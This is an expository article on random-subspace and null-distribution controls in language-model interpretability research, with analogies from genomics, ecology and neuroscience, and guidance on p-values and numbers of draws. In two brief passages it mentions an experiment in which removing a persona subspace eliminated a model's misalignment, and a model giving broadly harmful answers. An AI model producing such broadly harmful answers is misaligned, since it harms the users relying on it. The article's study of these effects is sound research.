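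In a language model, a dominant principal component is the counterpart of cell division. Suppose one component carries 90% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and the rest is spread evenly. Almost every random direction overlaps slightly with that component, which is so large that it usually accounts for most of the variance along the direction. A linear probe on 16 random directions could recover about 99% of the variation in the component, but ablating those directions would remove only about 0.4% of it. A random subspace can therefore be a demanding control for a probe and a very weak one for ablation.

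Ablating a direction can also fail as deleting cell-division genes did. Unless the direction is a principal component, perpendicular directions may still be correlated with it, so a probe can recover some of what the ablation removed. The equivalent of Venet and colleagues' adjustment is to subtract from every coordinate the part that the unwanted factor predicts.

### Matching expression level and gene length

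Matching the number of genes is not always enough, because some genes are easier to measure than others. RNA sequencing reads short fragments of RNA and counts how many came from each gene. Longer and more strongly expressed genes produce more fragments. Suppose a disease raises the expression of two genes by 20%, taking the count for a short gene from 100 to 120 and the count for a long one from 2,500 to 3,000. If the standard deviation of each count is about its square root, the short gene's increase is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between its two counts, and the long gene's is 6.7 times. A set of long genes would therefore seem to respond more strongly to the disease than a random set of the same size, even if the real response was identical. Later methods draw control genes with similar lengths or expression levels, or adjust for the difference.

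Gene length is fairly safe to match because its effect on the counts comes from the measurement. Expression level is less clearly safe, since cells may make more RNA from a gene because they depend on it. Matching a subspace's variance raises the same problem, since training may have increased variance along the directions the network relies on.

### Comparing ecological samples of different sizes

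Ecologists face a simpler problem of size when they count species, because a larger sample usually contains more of them. Rarefaction corrects for this by calculating how many species a larger sample would be expected to contain if it were cut down to the size of a smaller one. For a sample of N individuals, with Nᵢ from species i, the expected number of species in a random subset of n individuals is

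E(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that the subset misses species i altogether.

Suppose a net in one pond catches ten insects from four species, with 6, 2, 1 and 1 individuals, and a net in another pond catches five insects from three species. There are 252 ways to choose five of the first pond's ten insects. Every subset includes the most common species, since only four insects belong to the others. The species with two individuals is missing from 56 of the subsets, so it appears with probability 0.78. Each species with one individual appears with probability 0.5. Five randomly chosen insects from the first pond therefore include an expected 1 + 0.78 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.78 species, slightly fewer than the second pond's three.

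Correcting for size can reverse a conclusion. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, recounts that ecologists once took the low number of species per genus on islands as evidence that closely related species compete. But islands have fewer species than mainlands, and smaller random selections of species also have fewer species per genus. Islands turned out to have slightly more species per genus than random selections of the same size, the opposite of what competition would produce.

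Critics of rarefaction object that it discards valid data. The dispute has been especially sharp in microbiology, where one sample may yield many times more DNA sequences than another. Cutting every sample to the size of the smallest can hide rare species and real differences. Drawing only one random subset also adds noise. In the pond example, a subset of five insects could contain anywhere from one to four species. Defenders reply that the formula, or an average over many subsets, removes this noise, and that comparing unequal samples without correction is misleading. The main alternative is to estimate how many species the smaller sample missed, which keeps all the data but requires assumptions about unseen species.

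Amematsro and colleagues used the same idea when they cut their population of cortical neurons to the size of their motor-unit population. A random subset of neurons is well defined because neurons are discrete, but there are several ways to reduce the dimension of a subspace, and they can give very different results. In the toy space, the 20-dimensional subspace containing the ten strong coordinates and ten weak ones carries 91.1% of the variance. Within it, a randomly oriented ten-dimensional subspace carries 45.6% on average, while the top ten principal components carry 90%. Averaging over random orientations is closest to rarefaction, but it treats the strong and weak directions as interchangeable.

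### Birds on random islands

A long argument about controls in ecology began in 1975, when Jared Diamond described pairs of similar bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that never lived on the same island. For example, some islands had one species of fruit-eating pigeon and some had another, but none had both. *How Do Communities Come Together?*, by Gotelli, explains that Diamond called this pattern a checkerboard and attributed it to competition.

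In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that some pairs of species would share no islands even if neither affected the other. They represented an archipelago as a table with a row for each species, a column for each island, and a 1 wherever a species was present. They then generated random tables that preserved the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island. Many of the patterns that Diamond attributed to competition also appeared in the random tables. Diamond had not published the full data for the Bismarcks, so Connor and Simberloff could not test his original claim directly and used other archipelagos, including Vanuatu.

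Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected that the random tables already contained the effects of competition. If a species is absent from many islands because a rival drove it out, competition has lowered its row total, and every random table has that same lower total. Suppose, for example, that two species live on four islands, two islands each, and never meet. Each island then has exactly one species. Six tables have these row and island totals, and the species never meet in any of them, so the test could not detect competition however strong it was. If the islands' totals could vary, the species would be apart in only one of every six arrangements.

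Gotelli's 2001 essay gives ecologists' names for the two ways a control can fail. The "Narcissus effect" occurs when the control includes the process being tested, and the "Jack Horner effect" occurs when the control is so loose that even random data look structured.

*Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) measured both risks by testing nine kinds of random table on data with known structure. The table below shows four of them, with their results for 17 species of West Indian finches on 19 islands. The score in the third column is the number of islands that had only the first species of a pair multiplied by the number that had only the second, averaged over all pairs. A higher score means the species keep apart more. The false-positive rates come from artificial random data and should be about 10%.

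| What the random tables keep | Expected pairs that never meet | Expected separation score | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of totals | 71.2 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Species per island | 71.7 | 7.30 | 70% |
| Islands per species | 94.9 | 2.93 | 6% |
| Both sets of totals | 89.3 | 2.75 | 6% |
| *Observed in the finches* | *91* | *3.79* | |

The choice of control reverses the result for the finches. Their separation score is low compared with control tables that don't keep the number of islands per species, as if the species tended to live together, but high compared with tables that keep it, as competition would predict. Some of these finches live on one island and others are widespread, and such unequal totals lower the score whether or not the species compete. The number of species pairs that never share an island changes in the opposite direction, from well above the controls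 that don't keep the totals to about the same as those that do.

The false-positive rates support keeping the number of islands per species fixed. But in three of Gotelli's four kinds of artificial data, each species already kept its number of islands, so this advantage comes partly from how Gotelli built the test. The test also cannot show whether competition had changed those numbers, and Gotelli accepts that it may have.

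Gotelli also tested whether the tight control could miss a real pattern, by gradually scrambling an artificial table in which 100 of 190 pairs never met. With both sets of totals fixed, the separation score stayed significant until about half of the entries had moved, but the count of pairs that never met often lost significance almost immediately. A control can therefore be too tight for one measure and work well for another on the same data.

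The two sides still disagreed decades later. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* (2009), which Diamond co-wrote, compared each pair of species with a million random communities. In both archipelagos, pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to share unusually few islands. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, replied that two species might never meet simply because they live in different parts of an archipelago. They counted a pair as a true checkerboard only if the two species' ranges also overlapped more than expected.

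In the Bismarcks, 27 of 102 pairs from the same genus never shared an island, but 17 of those pairs had ranges that did not overlap. Only two pairs met the full definition, and none did when Connor and colleagues required the overlap to be statistically significant. They acknowledged that their earlier tables had added to the confusion, because a table of 1s and 0s contains no geographic information.

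Their figures do not entirely rule out Diamond's claim. Among pairs whose ranges overlapped, 10 of the 85 from the same genus (12%) never shared an island, compared with about 5% of other pairs. Ten pairs are too few to prove much, but the difference is in the direction Diamond predicted. Matching geography could also hide competition. In their random communities, Connor and colleagues placed each species only within the island groups where it already lived. If a rival had driven a species out of a whole group, every random community would reproduce its absence.

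### Overmatching

Epidemiologists call this problem overmatching. Suppose they compare lung cancer patients with healthy people to find out whether smoking causes the disease, and match the two groups on whether they carry a lighter. Most people who carry lighters smoke, so the healthy group would contain nearly as many smokers as the cancer group, and the comparison would hide much of the effect of smoking. Matching on age is better, because age affects the risk of cancer and smoking does not affect age.

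By the same reasoning, a control subspace should match its target on properties that would affect the measurement even if the researchers' claim were false, but not on properties that exist only because the claim is true. Dimension is usually safe to match because the researchers chose it. Variance, like the number of islands per species, is a harder case because it may be an effect of the structure being tested.

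However, a neuron's variance can change without any change in what the network does, which has no parallel in ecology. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If a researcher doubles its incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's variance is four times as large. Setting its output to zero does the same damage as before, yet a variance-matched control would now have to remove four times as much variance. The variance of a direction therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, which is a reason not to rely on a variance-matched control alone.

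Exact matching can also leave no alternatives to compare with, as in the example of two species on four islands. Suppose a control must be a copy of the target, rotated in a way that leaves the covariance matrix of the activations unchanged. The toy space allows many such rotations, because the ten strong coordinates all have the same variance and so do the 90 weak ones. If every principal component had a different variance, the rotation could only reverse individual components. Reversing a component does not change the subspace it spans, so if the target consisted of the top ten components, every control would be identical to it.

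### Four controls for brain responses to speech

When people listen to speech, their brain activity follows features of the sound, such as its envelope (the rise and fall of its loudness). Researchers measure this neural tracking by reconstructing the feature from the brain recording and correlating the reconstruction with the real feature. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) did this using scalp electrode recordings from 121 people who listened to a story of nearly 15 minutes.

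Raw correlations can be misleading. The team filtered the speech envelope to keep only fluctuations between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which removed almost all information about the speech. The filtered envelope still gave some of the highest correlations of the eight features tested. Such a narrow band is almost a single regular wave, and two waves of the same frequency are highly correlated whenever their peaks happen to line up.

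Geirnaert and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the correlation expected by chance, each of which replaces the real feature with an unrelated one. The table gives their results for the envelope in five-second windows.

| Control | What it keeps | Null hypothesis | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the samples | The values, but not their order | The response is unrelated to a version of the feature with no structure in time | Much the narrowest |
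| Shift the feature in time, moving the end to the start | The strength of each frequency | The response is unrelated to the feature at this particular alignment | Mean above zero, with a second bump at high correlations |
| Scramble the timing of each frequency | The strength of each frequency | The feature is random noise with this mix of frequencies | Broad and smooth |
| Use speech from another part of the story | The natural structure of speech | The response is no more related to this speech than to other speech | Single peak |

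Shuffling is too lenient because it turns a smooth signal into a jagged one, which rarely matches a smooth reconstruction. A five-second window contains 40 samples, so correlations with shuffled signals have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a correlation of 0.26 passes a 5% test. If neighbouring samples were so similar that the window held only about ten independent values, unrelated signals would have correlations above 0.26 nearly a quarter of the time.

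Shifting the feature has the opposite problem. Loudness changes slowly, so a small shift barely alters the envelope, and some of the controls still match the brain's response. The team calculates that a window would have to last more than four minutes to allow 100 independent shifts. Scrambling the frequencies avoids this, but it destroys the sudden onsets typical of speech and assumes that every stretch of speech has the same mix of frequencies.

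Geirnaert and colleagues chose speech from elsewhere in the story because each control is then a real signal with its own natural variation. They don't present this as the only correct control, since each method tests a different hypothesis. Their method assumes that the speech has similar statistics throughout the recording. According to the paper's summary, comparing the features with their null distributions reversed conclusions suggested by the raw correlations.

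The team decided against the alternative of training decoders on mismatched brain recordings and speech, then testing them on correctly matched pairs. That would show whether training had taught the decoder anything useful, but the team wanted to know whether the brain's response followed the speech. The first question is more relevant to claims about what a probe has learned, which is why control tasks retrain the probe.

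Each of the four controls has a rough counterpart in activation space. Sampling orientations uniformly is like shuffling, because neither reflects how unevenly the real variation is distributed. Covariance sampling is like scrambling the timing of each frequency, since it preserves how much activity lies in each direction but no finer structure. A control subspace that overlaps the target heavily is like a small shift in time. The nearest equivalent of speech from elsewhere in the story is a subspace that the network uses for an unrelated task, such as the addition subspace that Fadnavis and colleagues found with the same search they used to find their date subspace.

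An unrelated control is easier to find in a time series. The envelope is correlated with itself over only about 2.5 seconds, so segments a minute apart should be nearly independent. Geirnaert and colleagues warn, however, that mismatched segments can still produce spurious correlations in slower signals, such as recordings of blood flow. In activation space, no such distance guarantees that two tasks are unrelated. Addition and counting days may share directions because both involve numbers, so a comparison between them could hide something that the network uses for dates.

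Unrelated signals should have an average correlation of zero, so Geirnaert and colleagues could also tell from the average that something was wrong with the shifted feature. Researchers do not know how much damage ablating an unimportant subspace should cause. They can instead do what Gotelli did for islands and test their controls on artificial networks in which they already know which directions matter.

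## How many random draws a control needs

Each random subspace is one sample from a control's null distribution. A single draw gives a rough idea of where the distribution lies but not how widely it spreads. Suppose ablating the target lowers accuracy by 12 points and ablating one random subspace lowers it by 3. That 3-point drop could come from a distribution where nearly all random subspaces cause drops of 2 to 4 points, which would make the target exceptional, or from one where the drops range from 0 to 20 points, which would make it ordinary.

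A few draws give only a crude estimate of the spread. With three draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate, and with 20 draws it narrows to about 0.8 to 1.5 times.

### Random directions that worked as well as the real one

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models keep facts from different contexts apart. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and a later sentence mentions the cup again. The team tried to make the model Qwen2.5-3B give the cup's colour in the painting.

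They first built a steering direction by hand, subtracting the average activation for one context from the average for the other, and added it to the residual stream. The model switched colours at a rate of 0.48, and the rate stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 across repeats with different seeds. But three random directions of the same length, added at one layer, gave rates from 0.02 to 0.57. A researcher who used only one of these as a control could have concluded that the steering worked well or that it did worse than a random direction, depending on which one they drew.

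The team then used 20 random directions. They had tried several strengths for the hand-built direction and kept the best result, so they did the same for each random one. The rates for the random directions ranged from 0.16 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.40. The hand-built direction was therefore no better than a random direction, however stable its own rate was.

A learned subspace did much better. The team used distributed alignment search to find directions along which swapping activations between prompts changes the colour, then tested those directions on new prompts.

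| What the swap replaces | Rate of switching to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| Hand-built direction | 0.583 |
| Learned direction | 0.883 |
| Learned subspace of rank 2 | 0.967 |
| Learned subspace of rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 |

Across three seeds, the random swap stayed between 0.53 and 0.58. Random directions can therefore give similar results in one experiment and very different results in another on the same model, so researchers have to measure the spread separately for each kind of intervention. In two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, a single learned direction gave full control, while the random baselines reached 0.58 and 0.70.

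Random directions are an easy control for a learned subspace to beat. Testing the subspace in contexts it was not trained on gives stronger evidence. In Qwen, rank-8 subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, switched the colour in other kinds at an average rate of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.28 to 0.38 for random rank-8 subspaces. Steele and colleagues put these results on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (as good as in the original context), and decided in advance that a score of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. A rate of 0.81 scores 0.74 if the random rate is 0.28, but 0.69 if it is 0.38, so even in this test the conclusion could depend on how well they measured the random rate.

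### Calculating a p-value from the draws

If b of m random controls do at least as well as the target, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places when ranked with its m controls. The probability that b or fewer controls match or beat it would then be (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the same formula for shuffled data and notes that adding 1 means counting the real result as one of the draws.

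Researchers often use b/m instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. Using b/m also gives a p-value of zero whenever no control matches the target, and no correction for multiple tests can raise it above zero. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had a real effect.

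The table gives the smallest p-value possible with each number of draws. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all random subspaces that match the target when none of the drawn ones do.

| Draws | Smallest p-value | Share that could still match the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

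With few draws, a single control that does as well as the real result can determine whether that result is significant. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares a probe for word categories with 20 sets of shuffled labels, so the probe has to beat all 20 to reach p = 0.048. If one shuffled set did as well as the probe, the p-value would rise to 0.095. In the mental-spaces study, at least one of the 20 random directions beat the hand-built direction, so the p-value is at least 0.095.

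More draws make the comparison more precise, but they do not make a weak control stronger. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped the columns of language models' weight matrices by the words they promote, and computed a score from how much the weights varied within each group. Across 48 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with benchmark performance. When they regrouped the columns at random 128 times, the correlation averaged 0.216 and never reached 0.904, so p was 1/129, or 0.008. But grouping the columns by their weights, without using information about words, gave a correlation of 0.800, and the confidence interval for the difference from 0.904 included zero.

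### Repeating the training, the prompts or the settings

Many studies of language models repeat everything except the random draw. Nadaf trained the model three times with the same random subspace removed each time. The confidence intervals for that control reflect variation between prompts, not between subspaces.

To see what this leaves out, suppose an experiment uses D random subspaces and trains R models with each one removed. Ignoring variation between prompts, the variance of the average effect is

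σ²_draw/D + σ²_run/(DR),

where σ_draw is the standard deviation between subspaces and σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs with the same subspace. When D is 1, extra runs shrink only the second term. Extra prompts have the same limitation, because they pin down the effect of the one subspace without revealing what another would do.

Cui and colleagues edited weights to change a model's answers to factual questions, and made one random draw per case as a control. They tested 144 settings, which combined three kinds of edit, six choices of which weights to edit and eight amounts of editing, on 21 models. The edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average, compared with 3.13% for random edits of the same size. The 3.13% averages over many draws, which is better than reusing one. But with only one draw per case, the variation between draws can't be separated from the variation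 between models, facts and settings. The team says that this control is not a null distribution.

They also chose the strength of each edit by trying six values on the real edits, then used the same strength for the random ones. The random edits might have succeeded more often if their strength had also been tuned, as it was for Steele and colleagues' random directions.

Neuroscientists often use far more draws. Elsayed and colleagues used 10,000, and Chericoni and colleagues used 1,000. Computing an alignment index for each draw takes only a little matrix arithmetic, whereas testing an edit means running the language model again. Cui and colleagues also used more draws, 192 random directions per comparison, when they needed only to calculate how a direction affects the vocabulary.

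A paper should report the spread of its random draws as well as their average, even when it uses many draws. Park and colleagues averaged their random baseline for principal angles over 100 draws and their CKA baseline over 32, but gave only the averages. Readers can calculate the spread of the angles from theory, but not the spread of CKA, which depends on the activations.

Which repetitions matter depends on the claim. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with human brain responses, treats its training seeds as evidence only about further training runs of the same design. Generalising to other people or other sentences would have required separate scores for each participant and item. The unit of counting also affects significance. In one of Nadaf's experiments, which restricted where training could change the weights, the p-value was 0.033 when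 each test row counted separately and 0.052 when related prompts counted as one. If the control is a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, each draw should be a newly randomised network put through the whole analysis.

### When one draw may be enough

Researchers often know something about the null distribution beyond their random draws, so a single draw can be more informative than the table of p-values suggests. In Nadaf's experiment, for example, a random subspace would contain less than 1% of an activation's squared length even if it had ten times the average share, which is very unlikely. It would therefore be surprising if another random subspace had eliminated misalignment, as the persona subspace did. A second draw would add little to that comparison, and more draws would not correct the mismatch in activity.

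The same reasoning does not apply to added vectors, because the researcher sets their length and every draw makes an equally large change. With added vectors, a single draw is safer if the outcome is hard to produce by accident. In the mental-spaces prompts, the model was choosing between two colours it had just read, so almost any disturbance might have changed its choice. A random vector is much less likely to make a well-behaved model give broadly harmful answers.

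A few draws can show whether the choice of random vector matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors to standardise the effect of steering on multiple-choice answers. For three of the four answer formats, the effect was about 5 units, and changing the random vector moved it by less than half a unit. For the fourth, which lists the answers in reversed order, the effect averaged zero and ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 across draws. One draw would have been enough to detect the three large effects, but it could have made the fourth look either positive or negative.

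*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that random vectors alone could greatly change a model's score for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each comparison used 20 random vectors. The effects of all three steering vectors selected for one model fell within or near the random range. The effect of a vector for another model clearly exceeded it.

### One-sided tests, two-sided tests and many layers

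Researchers must decide which direction to test before they count controls. They count controls with at least as much overlap as the target to test whether two subspaces are more aligned than chance, and controls with no more overlap than the target to test whether the subspaces are more orthogonal than chance.

Researchers who would report a surprising result in either direction should double the smaller one-sided p-value. For example, if 12 of 999 controls overlap no more than the target does, the one-sided p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013, and the two-sided p-value is 0.026. With doubling, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from 19 draws is 0.10, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 39 draws. When only the sign is arbitrary, researchers can compare absolute values instead, as *The Granularity Axis* (2026) does for the cosine between two directions.

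Testing many layers raises the number of draws needed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 48 layers a 5% threshold becomes about 0.001. A p-value that low requires at least 959 draws per layer, or about 46,000 ablations in total. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each test that passes, but the smallest p-value still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

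Comparing the target's largest effect with the largest in each random set, as for a sweep over k, requires far fewer ablations. If each set has one random subspace per layer, 19 sets can give p = 0.05 and take 912 control ablations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this approach to search a dictionary for the feature that differs most between two sets of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55, while the largest under shuffled labels averaged 1.43. None of 200 shuffles reached the real value, so p was 1/201. If the dictionary has 32,000 features, a Bonferroni correction would have required about 640,000 shuffles.

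Correction should cover every choice the researchers could have made after seeing the results. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests whether four attention heads that mattered in an ablation test also rank highly for copying text. All four were in the top 38 of 192, which gives p = 0.0013. Allowing for a search over three scores and three cut-offs raised the p-value about tenfold, to 0.0133, which is still below 0.05.

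### When the control has no effect

Showing that a target is special requires comparing its effect directly with the control's. Researchers sometimes argue instead that the target's effect is significant and the control's is not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. Suppose ablating the target lowers accuracy by 10 points, ablating a random subspace lowers it by 5, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 4. Only the first drop is significantly different from zero, but the difference between the drops is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, so it could easily be noise.

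A control may also have no visible effect because it barely touches anything the network uses. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a direction that makes a model more likely to decline to answer. Random directions produced no clear trend in a single run, and the paper concludes that the real direction's effect comes from its orientation. The control does make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of the same length would have this effect. But directions for other concepts, or other high-variance directions, might also make the model decline to answer, and the control can't rule this out because random directions are nearly orthogonal to all of them.

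A random direction can also affect the outputs. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of outputs labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength. Compared with that control, steering towards social outputs raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8, so steering towards them seemed to work better. Compared with no steering, the changes were 17.1 and 24.4 points, so steering away seemed to work better. The paper describes its single random direction as a limited control for this reason.

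### When every draw needs a training run

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, which may be too many if each one requires training a model. With fewer runs, researchers can often learn more by removing a different random subspace in each. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between random subspaces and 3 points between training runs with the same subspace. Training three models with the same subspace removed gives an average with a standard error of 10.1 points. Removing a different subspace in each of the three runs lowers it to 6.0 points. The spread across these runs then includes variation from both the subspaces and training, but repeated runs with the target subspace removed can indicate how much comes from training.

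Researchers could also choose controls by ablating several hundred random subspaces in an already trained model, which takes less compute than training, and then using the most damaging few in the full training experiment. Those would be a harder test than typical draws, though the subspaces that matter after training may differ from those that matter during it. Researchers can also stop early when the controls do well. If three of the first five match the target, the p-value after 19 draws cannot be below 4/20, or 0.20.

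With only a few draws, a paper should report each control's result separately, state how many different subspaces the results came from and explain what else varied between runs. It should also say whether the controls had the same choice of layers and strengths as the target. With three controls, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25 even if all three fall short of the target, so readers have to judge a large gap by its size and by what is known about random subspaces in that experiment. If a paper tests one draw and finds no effect, it should report that "a random subspace had no effect" rather than generalize to all random subspaces.
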